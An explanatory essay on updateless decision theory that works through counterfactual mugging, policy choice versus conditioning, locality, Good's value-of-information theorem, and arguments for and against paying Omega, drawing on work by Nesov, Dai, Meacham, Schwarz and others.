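# Updateless decision theory: choosing by prior expected value instead of conditioning on observations

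## What does it mean to decide from the prior rather than from the evidence?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. A standard Bayesian agent revises its probabilities to fit the evidence, then picks the action that looks best by the revised probabilities. An updateless agent instead uses the probabilities it held before any evidence came in to work out which rule for acting looks best, then does what that rule prescribes for its situation. The two procedures usually lead to the same action, and UDT was developed for the cases where they differ.

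### The vocabulary, by way of a commute

A woman takes the train or the bus to work each morning. The train is quicker, but a fault on the line delays it one morning in five. Her phone warns her before most faults, but it occasionally gives a false alarm.

A *possible world* is one complete way things might be, including what the agent sees and does in it. If we leave her choice open, her morning can go four ways. Her *prior* (or a priori probability) is the probability she gives each of them before she looks at the phone.

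| Line | Phone | Prior weight | Weight after she sees a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| fault | warning | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| fault | blank | 0.05 | 0 |
| clear | warning | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| clear | blank | 0.70 | 0 |

The full column of prior weights is her *measure* over worlds. One can read each weight as how probable she finds that world or, less commonly, as how much she cares about what happens there.

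The last column shows *updating*, also called conditioning. The warning is an *observation* that conflicts with the two worlds in which the phone stays blank. She sets the weight of those worlds to zero and rescales the others to add up to one, so 0.15 and 0.10 become 0.60 and 0.40.

*Utility* is a number for how much she values an outcome. Suppose a normal train ride has a utility of 10, a bus ride 6, and a train stuck behind a fault 0. *Expected utility* is the average of those utilities, weighted by probability. With a warning on the screen, the train has an expected utility of 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the bus has 6, so she takes the bus. With a blank screen, the chance of a fault drops to one in fifteen and the train's expected utility rises to about 9.3, so she takes the train.

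So far she has chosen each *action* after looking. She could instead have chosen a *policy* the night before, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. Two observations and two actions allow four policies. Each has a *prior expected utility*, its average utility over all the worlds, weighted by the prior. This is 8 for always taking the train, 6 for always taking the bus, and 5.5 for taking the train only when the phone warns against it. For taking the bus on a warning and the train otherwise, it is 0.25 × 6 + 0.70 × 10 = 8.5, the highest of the four. These are the same actions she chose when she decided after looking. The two methods agree because what she would do on seeing a warning makes no difference on the mornings when she sees none.

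### The counterfactual mugging

Deciding from the prior does make a difference in a case from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, March 2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Omega, a stock character in puzzles of this kind, is perfectly honest and can predict what an agent would do, even in situations that never arise. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this to the agent and reports that the coin landed tails. Should the agent pay?

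Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. Paying changes nothing else in the world, and Omega will never come back, so the agent cannot treat the $100 as an investment in its reputation. With advance notice, the agent might have bound itself to pay by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused Omega, but it first hears of the game after the toss. A postscript addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Nesov stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches, so hardly any other version of the agent receives the $10,000.

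Assume that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. On heads it has nothing to decide, so there are only two policies to compare, paying when asked and refusing when asked. By the prior, with heads and tails at one half each:

- paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refusing is worth $0

After the agent sees tails and updates, heads has weight zero and tails has weight one:

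- paying is worth 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100
- refusing is worth $0

An *updateful* agent chooses by the updated probabilities and keeps its $100, while an *updateless* agent chooses by the original prior and pays. They agree on all the facts, including that the coin landed tails and that no $10,000 is coming, but they use different weights to judge the options. Here, updating gives zero weight to the worlds where the coin landed heads, which are the only ones in which a willingness to pay earns anything.

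The updateful agent would have signed that contract if someone had offered it before the toss, but it refuses to pay after losing the toss. It therefore lacks *dynamic consistency*, which means choosing at each moment what one would earlier have wanted to commit to. People disagree about whether this is a fault in the agent or just bad luck with the coin. Nesov did not try to settle the question, and ended the post by asking readers whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning.

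Decision theorists had long argued about how to connect an action with its outcomes, which is a separate question from whether to condition on observations. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The difference matters if, say, a genetic lesion both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking might then be evidence of cancer without doing any harm. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the evidential quantity as E(U | A = a), the average utility U among agents who actually take action a, and the causal one as E(U(a)), the average utility if something outside the model set everyone's action to a. He finds that decades of debate have produced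 no consensus on which theory is right.

As usually stated, causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) both use the agent's current probabilities, the ones it has after conditioning on everything it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make this point when they contrast picking the best action given an observation, which both theories do, with picking the best mapping from observations to actions. In counterfactual mugging, once the agent has seen tails, paying Omega $100 neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. CDT and EDT therefore both refuse to pay, at least if the agent is sure that it is not a simulation Omega is running to make the prediction.

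### Where the idea came from

Soares and Fallenstein trace policy choice from the philosopher David Gauthier, through a paper by three other philosophers, to Wei Dai's 2009 decision theory. They make the connection look closer than it is.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if I can sincerely assure you that I will help you in return, but I am moving to Florida after my harvest, so helping you would take work and gain me nothing. If at each point I do whatever is best for me from then on, I know I won't help you, so I can't give the assurance, and I harvest alone. Gauthier proposed evaluating ways of deliberating first and actions second. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, counting the opportunities it opens up. An action is rational if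 it results from such deliberation, even when another action would be better at the time.

That is close to policy choice, but Gauthier stopped short of it. In this paper he gave up his earlier view that later deliberation should defer to earlier deliberation. In one of his examples, exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to me and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, against a sure 5 if nobody helps. The expected value is 6.4, so the exchange looks good in advance. If it then turns out to be worth 0, Gauthier held, I should not keep my word, because keeping it would leave me worse off than if I had never given it. He relaxed this for standing policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating against price cuts, provided that the agent still expects to do better than it would have done with no policy. An agent facing Omega after tails, in a deal that will never recur,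 has no such prospect, so by Gauthier's 1994 test it looks free to refuse.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which choosing a whole plan leads to a different result from choosing its parts one at a time. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but if she eats infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Taking any one piece gets her more apple, whatever she does with the others. So if she decides piece by piece, and believes that no choice influences the later ones, she takes them all and is expelled. If she could choose the complete list at once, she could take the first million pieces and stay. Eve observes nothing new and her values never change, so the different results come from choosing a whole plan, not from updating.

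Its inventors did not recommend choosing by plans either. They defended ordinary causal decision theory and denied that sequences of choices are subject to any norms of rationality beyond those for single choices. They concluded that Eve lacks the power to bind herself, and that this does not make her irrational.

In March 2009, Nesov presented a case that removes everything except the observation. Gauthier's farmer has already had his crops brought in and has given his word. The agent facing Omega has received nothing and promised nothing, so its only reason to pay is a payoff in a world that it knows is not the real one.

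In August of the same year, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gave a general procedure, later named "updateless decision theory", that makes the agent pay without a special rule for Omega. (In Dai's version, Omega asks for money on heads instead of tails.) Dai combined ideas from discussions on LessWrong, partly because the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published his own theory, which people there kept mentioning. In Dai's design, the agent is an algorithm that cares about how a list of possible worlds turns out, and it picks the output with the best expected result across the list. It has no separate step for updating. The agent can ignore any world that never gives it the input it has just received and does not otherwise depend on its answer to that input, because the answer makes no difference there. It does not have to set that world's probability to zero and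 rescale the rest.

Academic philosophy arrived at a similar rule almost at once. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, was answering Arntzenius and his co-authors. To excuse a theory on the ground that its followers would do fine if they could bind themselves is, he objected, to say that they would do fine in some other situation. The excuse might hold if every rule led such agents to disaster, but not every rule does. His own candidate, "cohesive" decision theory, ranks each complete strategy S by

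CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is the utility it initially assigned to w. The agent then performs whichever act the best strategy picks out for its present situation. This is prior expected utility under another name.

Meacham also found the word "initial" problematic. The commuter's weights are not prior to all evidence, since they rest on years of catching trains. Using an agent's actual first beliefs as the standard seemed arbitrary to him, and he preferred the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence.

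### An updateless agent still looks

An updateless agent still uses its observations, although the name suggests that it settles on one action and sticks to it whatever happens. A policy is a list of responses to observations, so the agent has to look in order to know which response applies. The best of the commuter's four policies sends her to the bus on some mornings and to the train on others. Meacham answers the same worry about his own theory by explaining that current beliefs don't affect how strategies are ranked, but do affect which act a strategy selects.

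Dai gives an example in which the agent appears to update. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, earning a score that rewards well-placed confidence. The agent compares policies by their average score over every order in which the balls could come out, and it never reweights those orders. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent therefore states one half before the first draw and four ninths after drawing a red ball, as a Bayesian would.

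The weights by which the agent judges policies stay fixed, whatever it observes. A puzzle in the comments under Nesov's post illustrates this. A box contains either Omega, ready to play the usual game, or a second being called No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The chance of No-mega is p, and the agent knows p before it opens the box. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. If p is 0.4 and the agent opens the box, finds Omega, and hears that the coin landed tails, it knows that No-mega is not there. But it keeps its $100 because it still gives No-mega a weight of 0.4 when it compares the two policies.

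## When do the two methods agree, and when do they come apart?

The commuter chose the same actions whether she fixed a policy the night before or decided after looking at her phone, but the agent facing Omega chose differently depending on whether it decided before or after its observation. A few lines of algebra show why the two cases differ.

### Splitting the sum

Let P(w) be the prior weight of world w, and let U(w, π) be the utility of following policy π in that world. As in the commuter's table, w leaves the agent's own choice open but settles what the agent observes, and P(w) is the same for every policy. The prior expected utility of π is

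EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) U(w, π)

A further premise, *locality*, is that the utility in each world depends only on the action the agent takes in response to its observation in that world. The commuter's problem satisfies locality because what she would do if she received a warning doesn't affect mornings without one.

Each world contains one observation, so the worlds fall into groups, one for each observation o. Within a group, P(w) equals P(o) × P(w | o), by the definition of conditional probability. Adding up the worlds group by group gives

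EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) E[U | o, π(o)]

where E[U | o, π(o)] is the expected utility of the action π(o) by the probabilities the agent would have after conditioning on o. The action for each observation appears in one term and nowhere else, so the agent can find the best policy by finding the best action for each observation separately. The factor P(o) makes no difference to that search. It multiplies the scores of all the actions available at o by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. The policy with the highest prior expected utility therefore prescribes, at every observation with a prior weight above zero, an action that also looks best after updating.

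In the commuter's case the terms are:

| | Warning | Blank screen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 | 0.75 × 9.33 = 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Bus | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 | 6.0 |

Her best policy takes the larger number from each column, for a total of 8.5. If she sees a warning and keeps using her prior, she compares 1.0 with 1.5, because the blank-screen column adds the same amount to both options and cancels. If she updates, she deletes that column and divides the warning column by 0.25, so she compares 4 with 6. The bus is better either way. Updating is just a convenience here, because the terms it removes would have cancelled anyway.

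### Ten predictions from one urn

The urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* works the same way, except that the agent makes ten predictions in every world, one before each draw. The five red and five white balls can come out in 252 equally likely colour sequences. A stated probability q of red scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, and the agent's utility is the total score over the ten draws. Each prediction affects only the score for its own draw, so the expected utility again splits into separate terms, one for every history of draws the agent might have seen.

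Of the 252 sequences, 56 begin with two reds, 70 begin with a red and then a white, and 126 begin with a white. The prediction q that the agent makes after a single red ball therefore contributes

(56/252) log₂ q + (70/252) log₂(1 − q)

to its prior expected score. This is largest when 56/q = 70/(1 − q), which gives q = 56/126 = 4/9. For the first prediction of all, the counts are 126 and 126, so the best q is 1/2. The agent never removed the 126 sequences that begin with a white ball from its prior. They are missing from the expression because a prediction made after a red ball cannot affect the score in any of them. A Bayesian who had conditioned on the red ball would write 126 in place of 252. That doubles the whole expression and leaves the best q at 4/9.

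This policy scores about −7.98 in every sequence, against −10 for an agent that says one half every time. Dai pointed out that the agent could get close to the best policy by brute force. Without conditioning on anything, it could generate random functions from histories to predictions, work out each one's average score, and keep the best.

The easy case is when scores simply add up, but the value of an early choice often depends on later ones, as when an investor's first purchase pays off only if she buys something else to go with it. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, worked out that ordinary conditioning still works in such cases if the agent never forgets anything and only chance and its own moves determine what happens. The agent can then start from the last decision and work backwards, conditioning at each step on what it would know by then. So locality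 can be looser than the version above. Utility in a world may depend on everything the agent does in that world, as long as it does not depend on what the agent would have done in some other one.

This method fails when the agent forgets. A driver who cannot tell one junction from the next makes the same observation twice on a single journey and has to use the same rule both times. The method also fails when there is what AlephNeil calls a "telepathic robot", such as Omega. This is a mechanical part of the world that responds to the agent's strategy for some situation, whether or not the agent ever faces it.

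### A card game without Omega

Suppose the agent changes its action at one observation o, and let ΔU(w) be the resulting change in utility in world w. Without locality, the change in prior expected utility is

Σ_(w with o) P(w) ΔU(w) + Σ_(w without o) P(w) ΔU(w)

An agent that updates on o drops the sum over worlds without o. Under locality that sum is zero, so dropping it doesn't change the agent's choice. If the sum is not zero, the two methods may still agree, but they disagree when it has the opposite sign to the sum over worlds with o and is larger in magnitude.

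This sum can be large even without a magical predictor like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example with two ordinary players. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is Low. Bob loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating his true belief. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in the next room and cannot see her face. They play once, Alice's card is Low, and she must decide whether to show it.

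She has four policies:

| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide either card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show Low, hide High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show either card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide Low, show High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If she hides both cards, Bob learns nothing and says one half. Under any other policy, he can work out which card she has. His stated probability averages one half over the two cards under every policy, but her loss is the square of that probability, so she loses less on average if he always says one half than if he says zero for one card and one for the other.

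When an updateful Alice holds the Low card, she gives no weight to the case where she drew the High card. Showing the Low card costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob thinks she would hide either card, or a dollar if he thinks she would hide only a High one. So she shows it. Bob knows she would, so when she draws a High card and hides it, he infers that it is High and she loses a dollar.

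An updateless Alice hides the Low card and accepts the 25-cent loss. Compared with showing Low and hiding High, this adds 0.5 × 25¢ = 12.5¢ to her expected loss when the card is Low and saves her 0.5 × 75¢ = 37.5¢ when it is High. Locality fails because her loss with a High card depends on what she would have done with a Low one. Demski and Garrabrant note that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although Bob needs only an accurate idea of how Alice thinks. The same reasoning explains why a press officer might refuse to comment even when there is nothing to hide. If she commented whenever there was nothing to hide, her silence would reveal that there was something.

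Choosing between policies is not enough to make Alice hide the card. If she looks at it, puts all her weight on Low and only then ranks the four policies, hiding either card still comes out 25 cents worse than showing Low. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that, to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent has to choose a policy and also stop conditioning on what it has seen. They found it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions acts differently if it chooses policies instead of actions. They also note that updating can matter only where the agent chooses how to respond to observations. In a game where each player moves once and observes nothing first, the updateful and updateless versions of a theory prescribe the same move.

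### The theorems in favour of conditioning

Some well-known theorems seem to support the updateful Alice. Peter M. Brown proved one of them in 1976. It concerns a person who knows that she will soon learn which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true, and that she will then take whatever action looks best by her revised credences (her degrees of belief). She chooses in advance a rule for revising them. Brown showed that, by her present credences, no rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning.

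The proof in *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) is roughly the derivation above in reverse. After she learns E, the conditioner's action is at least as good as any other by the credences c(w | E). Multiplying both sides of that inequality by c(E) and summing over every E she might learn gives an inequality in her present credences. The proof writes utility as U(a, w), a function of the world and the one act she performs in it, so locality is built into the notation. Alice's loss with a High card cannot be written this way because it also depends on her act in the other world.

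Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved a similar result about belief. They replaced practical utility with epistemic utility, which depends on the actual state of the world and on the agent's credences over the possible states. Under their conditions, conditioning is the only rule for revising credences that maximises expected epistemic utility. One condition is that agents, whatever their credences, should expect those credences to be more accurate than any others, as the urn's logarithmic score ensures.

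Locality is much easier to accept for beliefs. How accurate Alice is about a Low card doesn't depend on what she would have believed about a High one. An updateless Alice can therefore accept Greaves and Wallace's theorem. She has the same beliefs about her card as the updateful Alice, and a theorem about accuracy doesn't settle which weights she should use to make decisions.

The third classical result, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, is that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by collecting free information before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The commuter's table shows how the proof works. Without her phone she has to pick one row, and the better row totals 8.0. With the phone she can pick the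 larger entry in each column, for a total of 8.5. Adding up the larger entry from each column can never give less than the total of either row, so checking the phone for free can't leave her worse off in expectation.

Ahmed and Salow explain the proof in *Don't Look Now* by analogy with taxes. Suppose a government wants to maximise total income, and can either set one tax regime for the whole United States or give each state the regime that is best for it. The state-by-state scheme does at least as well in every state, and therefore at least as well overall. The proof, like this argument, needs the cases to be independent. If Alabama's tax rates changed incomes in Wyoming, choosing the best rates for each state separately could leave the whole country poorer.

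### Paying not to look

Suppose that before the game starts, Alice can choose either to look at her card or to leave it face down and decide blind whether Bob gets to see it. Bob will know whether she looked. If she decides blind, she hides the card, Bob says one half, and she loses 25 cents. If an updateful Alice looks, she will show a Low card and hide a High one. Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, so her expected loss is 50 cents. She can work this out beforehand, so she would pay up to 25 cents not to look.

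Good's formula leads to the opposite choice if she wrongly assumes that Bob will keep saying one half whenever he sees no card. He says one half only if she would also hide a Low card. Under the wrong assumption, looking seems to let her lose nothing with a Low card and only 25 cents with a High one, an average of 12.5 cents.

This case doesn't contradict Good's proof, which assumes that making the observation does not affect anything relevant to the decision. Skyrms lists this among the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge* and illustrates how it can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Alice's look changes what Bob infers from a hidden card, so a defender of Good can fairly say that it violates the assumption.

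Looking at the card, however, costs an updateless Alice nothing. She hides the card whatever it is and loses the same 25 cents as she would have without looking. Looking costs the updateful Alice money because of how she will respond to the information. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by contrast, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a summary that names the novel's villain. The summary would spoil the novel for any reader, so both updateless and updateful agents have reason not to read it.

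Alice also differs from Ulysses, whom Skyrms discusses as someone with good reason to restrain his future self. Ulysses expects the sirens to make him think that the rocks are safe, and he guards against this change of belief because he does not regard it as learning. Alice expects to form a true belief about her card and to reason flawlessly from it, yet she would also like to restrain her future self.

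Skyrms gives another case of an agent refusing free information, based on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it holds the $1,000,000. If the predictor first offers a free look inside the opaque box, and warns that her predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer, the agent refuses. It would take both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they were, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time, declining the look has an expected value of $600,000 and accepting it $401,000, so the agent would pay up to $199,000 not to look. If it instead ranked policies by their prior expected value,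 it could look and still take only the opaque box.

Skyrms argued that Good's result fails for EDT but holds for CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it peeks, so peeking does not reduce its winnings. But switching to CDT would not help an updateful Alice, because letting Bob know that she has looked causally affects what he infers. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in transparent Newcomb, where the contents of both boxes are visible from the start, a binding commitment would raise an updateful agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, whether the agent follows EDT or CDT.

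### What an updateless agent keeps of Good's advice

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the weaker principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. This is hard to dispute, because an agent that can choose how its action depends on the answer can also choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so it gains options without losing any.

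Good's result also requires that deciding after learning the answer lead to the same outcome as choosing the best pattern beforehand. An updateful Alice does not meet this requirement, because her best pattern is to hide either card, but after looking she shows the Low one. An updateless agent always meets it, since after looking it does whatever the best pattern prescribes.

Ahmed and Salow also doubted the link for other reasons, which expose two steps in the original derivation that have nothing to do with locality. The derivation treats the value of a policy as a weighted sum over worlds, and many people's attitudes to risk do not fit that form. For example, when a number is drawn from 1 to 100, most people prefer $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 over $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. If both options also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100, most people switch, because the second option now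 guarantees $1 million. If someone with these preferences learns before choosing that the number is not above 11, both pairs offer the same choice, so she cannot keep both preferences. For at least one of the pairs, she would rather not learn whether the number is above 11.

The derivation also conditions on the fact that the agent made a particular observation, and the observation itself may not tell the agent that much. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. If the true position is 53, the evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. For 60 cents, a person can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or one that pays $1 if it is odd. After a glance at 53, she thinks the bet on even has a two-thirds chance of winning, so she buys it and loses. She loses 60 cents in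 the same way at every other position. A policy of betting on the parity of the middle position would win 40 cents every time. But Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance does not enable her to follow this policy, because she cannot tell which three positions her evidence leaves open.

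## Why should worlds already ruled out by the evidence still count?

An agent that knows the coin landed tails also knows that paying Omega will cost it $100 and bring it nothing. Stastny, in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), points out that acting updatelessly means, almost by definition, doing something that looks bad in one's current judgment. Anyone who is not already an updateless agent needs a reason to act like one, and that reason can't assume the theory is correct. The several reasons people have offered rest on different premises, and some don't apply to an agent who first hears of the game after the toss.

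### A promise nobody made

One reason is dynamic consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Impatience is a familiar cause. Someone might value a payment by its size divided by the delay in weeks. A year in advance, $200 in 53 weeks looks almost twice as good to her as $100 in 52 weeks. Once the $100 is half a week away and the $200 is a week and a half away, she values them at 200 and 133 and takes the $100. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, uses this kind of discounting to explain why people keep snoozing their alarms, and introduces UDT as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency.

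The updateful agent facing Omega also reverses its ranking, though not out of impatience. Before the toss, it would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to hand over the $100 on tails. After tails, it would pay up to $100 to get rid of the device. Its values have not changed, and it has only learned which of two outcomes it had foreseen came up. The argument for paying also assumes that a rational agent should never need to spend money to restrain a later self that shares its values, reasons just as well and knows more. If so, the ranking after the toss is mistaken, since the ranking before it is ordinary expected utility.

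That premise is open to doubt. Someone who loses a fair bet would also rather keep her money, and nobody thinks this makes her preferences defective. She pays because she agreed to, whereas the agent facing Omega first heard of the game after the toss. It never held the earlier ranking or acted on it, so it is unclear why it should honour a commitment it did not make.

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defended a kind of commitment that needs no contract. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want later and avoids choices that those later wants could undermine. A *resolute* chooser fits its present choice to the plan it adopted earlier. Suppose Omega announces the game before the toss and no contract is available. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse to pay on tails, so it expects to gain nothing from the game. The resolute agent plans to pay, and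 pays on tails because that was the plan. McClennen's theory still requires an earlier plan, however, and the agent in Nesov's story had none.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory doesn't require a plan, since it can rank strategies that the agent never thought about. Meacham also objects to the excuse that agents do badly only when they cannot bind themselves, and argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. In the standard argument against circular preferences, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with what she started with, minus the fees. She too would avoid the loss if she could bind herself to stop trading. If being unable to bind oneself excuses the agent who refuses Omega, it seems to excuse her as well.

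This is a good reason to distrust the excuse, but it doesn't show that the agent should pay. The trader is certain to lose money, while the agent who refuses Omega does worse only on average across heads and tails. A critic can hold that only the certain loss is a sign of irrationality.

A recent proposal answers the objection by suggesting that a person who has made no commitment can make one now, by resolving to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Its proponent treats the study of such commitments as separate from decision theory. Refusing to pay may well be rational once the coin has landed, and a person who pays anyway does so out of something like loyalty to her past self, or cooperation with it. A defender of updating can accept nearly all of this, because the payer's reason at the moment of payment is the resolution she made when heads was still possible,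 not the heads world itself.

How much the resolution covers depends on when she makes it and which theory she follows. If she follows CDT and makes it on a Monday, she will cover only predictions that Omega makes after that, because nothing she does on Monday affects an earlier prediction. If she follows EDT, her resolution is also evidence about what Omega predicted on Sunday, so she will include Sunday's games, provided she doesn't yet know how the coins landed. Neither theory gives her a reason to include a game she already knows she has lost. UDT recommends paying even in that game, and even to an agent that came into existence after the toss. The proposal's author thinks nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this gap to matter much to them.

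### Who ends up richer?

Another argument is based on average winnings rather than promises. Agents who pay Omega do better on average than agents who refuse, so paying is rational if a procedure for choosing is rational when it succeeds. Gauthier and McClennen both defended versions of the idea that success makes a procedure rational.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, attacks a closely related argument from a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed. Their functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. In several puzzles, FDT and UDT both recommend acts that look bad given what the agent can see, but Yudkowsky and Soares argued that agents who follow FDT still end up with more utility.

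In one of Schwarz's examples, a man has a secret that would ruin him, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep it. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and normally threatens only those people. Suppose ruin costs $1 million and one prediction in ten million is wrong. A policy of paying then costs about $1, while a policy of refusing costs 10 cents on average, because the blackmailer hardly ever threatens someone who will refuse. Refusing therefore has the higher prior expected value, though paying would if the blackmailer erred more than about once in a million. Schwarz considers a man who follows FDT and receives a threat anyway. He could avoid ruin by paying $1, but under FDT he should refuse, because someone who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the man *has* received it.

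A commenter replied that the man can't assume he is real, because he might be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction. In that case, refusing would keep the real man safe. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz admits that neither he nor his opponents can prove their verdicts from neutral premises. But he denies that performance settles the matter, because there are two ways to measure it. One is to compare how agents do in a given decision, however they came to face it. By this measure, paying the blackmailer is better, and so is refusing Omega after tails. The other also counts how an agent's dispositions affect which decisions it faces. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would care about that effect, and Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in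 a world like ours. He considers the first measure a better test of a decision theory, though he says he can't prove that either.

Even the engineer's measure doesn't always favour FDT, since someone might punish FDT's followers and reward CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limited their claim to "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz objects that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. He knows of no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always comes out ahead. He adds that an engineer could change the agent's values instead of its decision theory. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay blackmail even if it follows CDT.

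Schwarz's first measure looks less natural in a game called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which two people on LessWrong thought of independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays finishes $9,900 ahead. An agent that considers only the world it can see, and treats its responses to heads and tails as independent, refuses and gets nothing. In the original game the updateless agent does better only on average, but here it does better whichever way the coin lands.

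This is a serious problem for the view that only the observed world can matter. But a critic pointed out that an updateful agent might also pay. If it uses the same reasoning to respond to heads and tails, it can treat paying now as settling what it would have done had the coin landed the other way, and so as earning $10,000 in the actual world. One of the game's inventors suggested charging $200 on tails, so that the agent could no longer assume it would respond to both results in the same way. In the original mugging, by contrast, an agent that has seen tails can expect no gain in the actual world.

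Dai has since raised a case in which an agent that updates does better than updateless ones. Suppose two of three agents are updateless and the third follows CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Two agents picked at random play a game once. If both cooperate they get 3 each, if both defect they get 1 each, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The updateless agents know that they reason alike, so each treats its own choice as settling the other's. An updateless agent that plays has an even chance of meeting the other one, so cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 1. Both therefore cooperate, while the CDT agent defects and gets 5 whenever it plays. It would get only 3 if it became updateless too, so it has no reason to switch.

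One reply is that an outsider profits in any group whose members mistake it for one of their own, so this weakness isn't special to updateless agents. That seems right, but it also means that the conclusion of the performance argument depends on the population.

Dai now sees whether a person should pay Omega as an interesting puzzle with no definitive answer, but is more confident that people should build AI systems that pay. Schwarz's two measures allow for both views, because a builder has good reason to consider the average over heads and tails, while someone who has already lost the toss may care only about what happens next.

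### Caring about worlds one is not in

A third argument treats the heads world as something that matters in its own right. It has three premises:

1. The heads world exists, or at least the agent cares for its own sake about what happens there.
2. Seeing tails tells the agent which world it is in, but doesn't make the other world matter less.
3. What the agent does on tails determines whether its counterpart on heads receives $10,000.

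If the heads world exists, the rules of the game guarantee the third premise. The second premise could be much weaker and the argument would still work. Suppose a dollar on heads matters c times as much to the agent as a dollar on tails. The agent should then pay whenever c × $10,000 exceeds $100, which means it needs to care more than one per cent as much about the heads world as about the tails world.

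On this view, the prior weights measure how much the agent cares about each world. The agent can pay without ignoring any evidence, because seeing tails showed only that it isn't in the heads world, not that the heads world is unreal. An updateful agent with the same concerns would therefore pay too. The argument is then easier to accept, but it no longer gives much reason to avoid updating.

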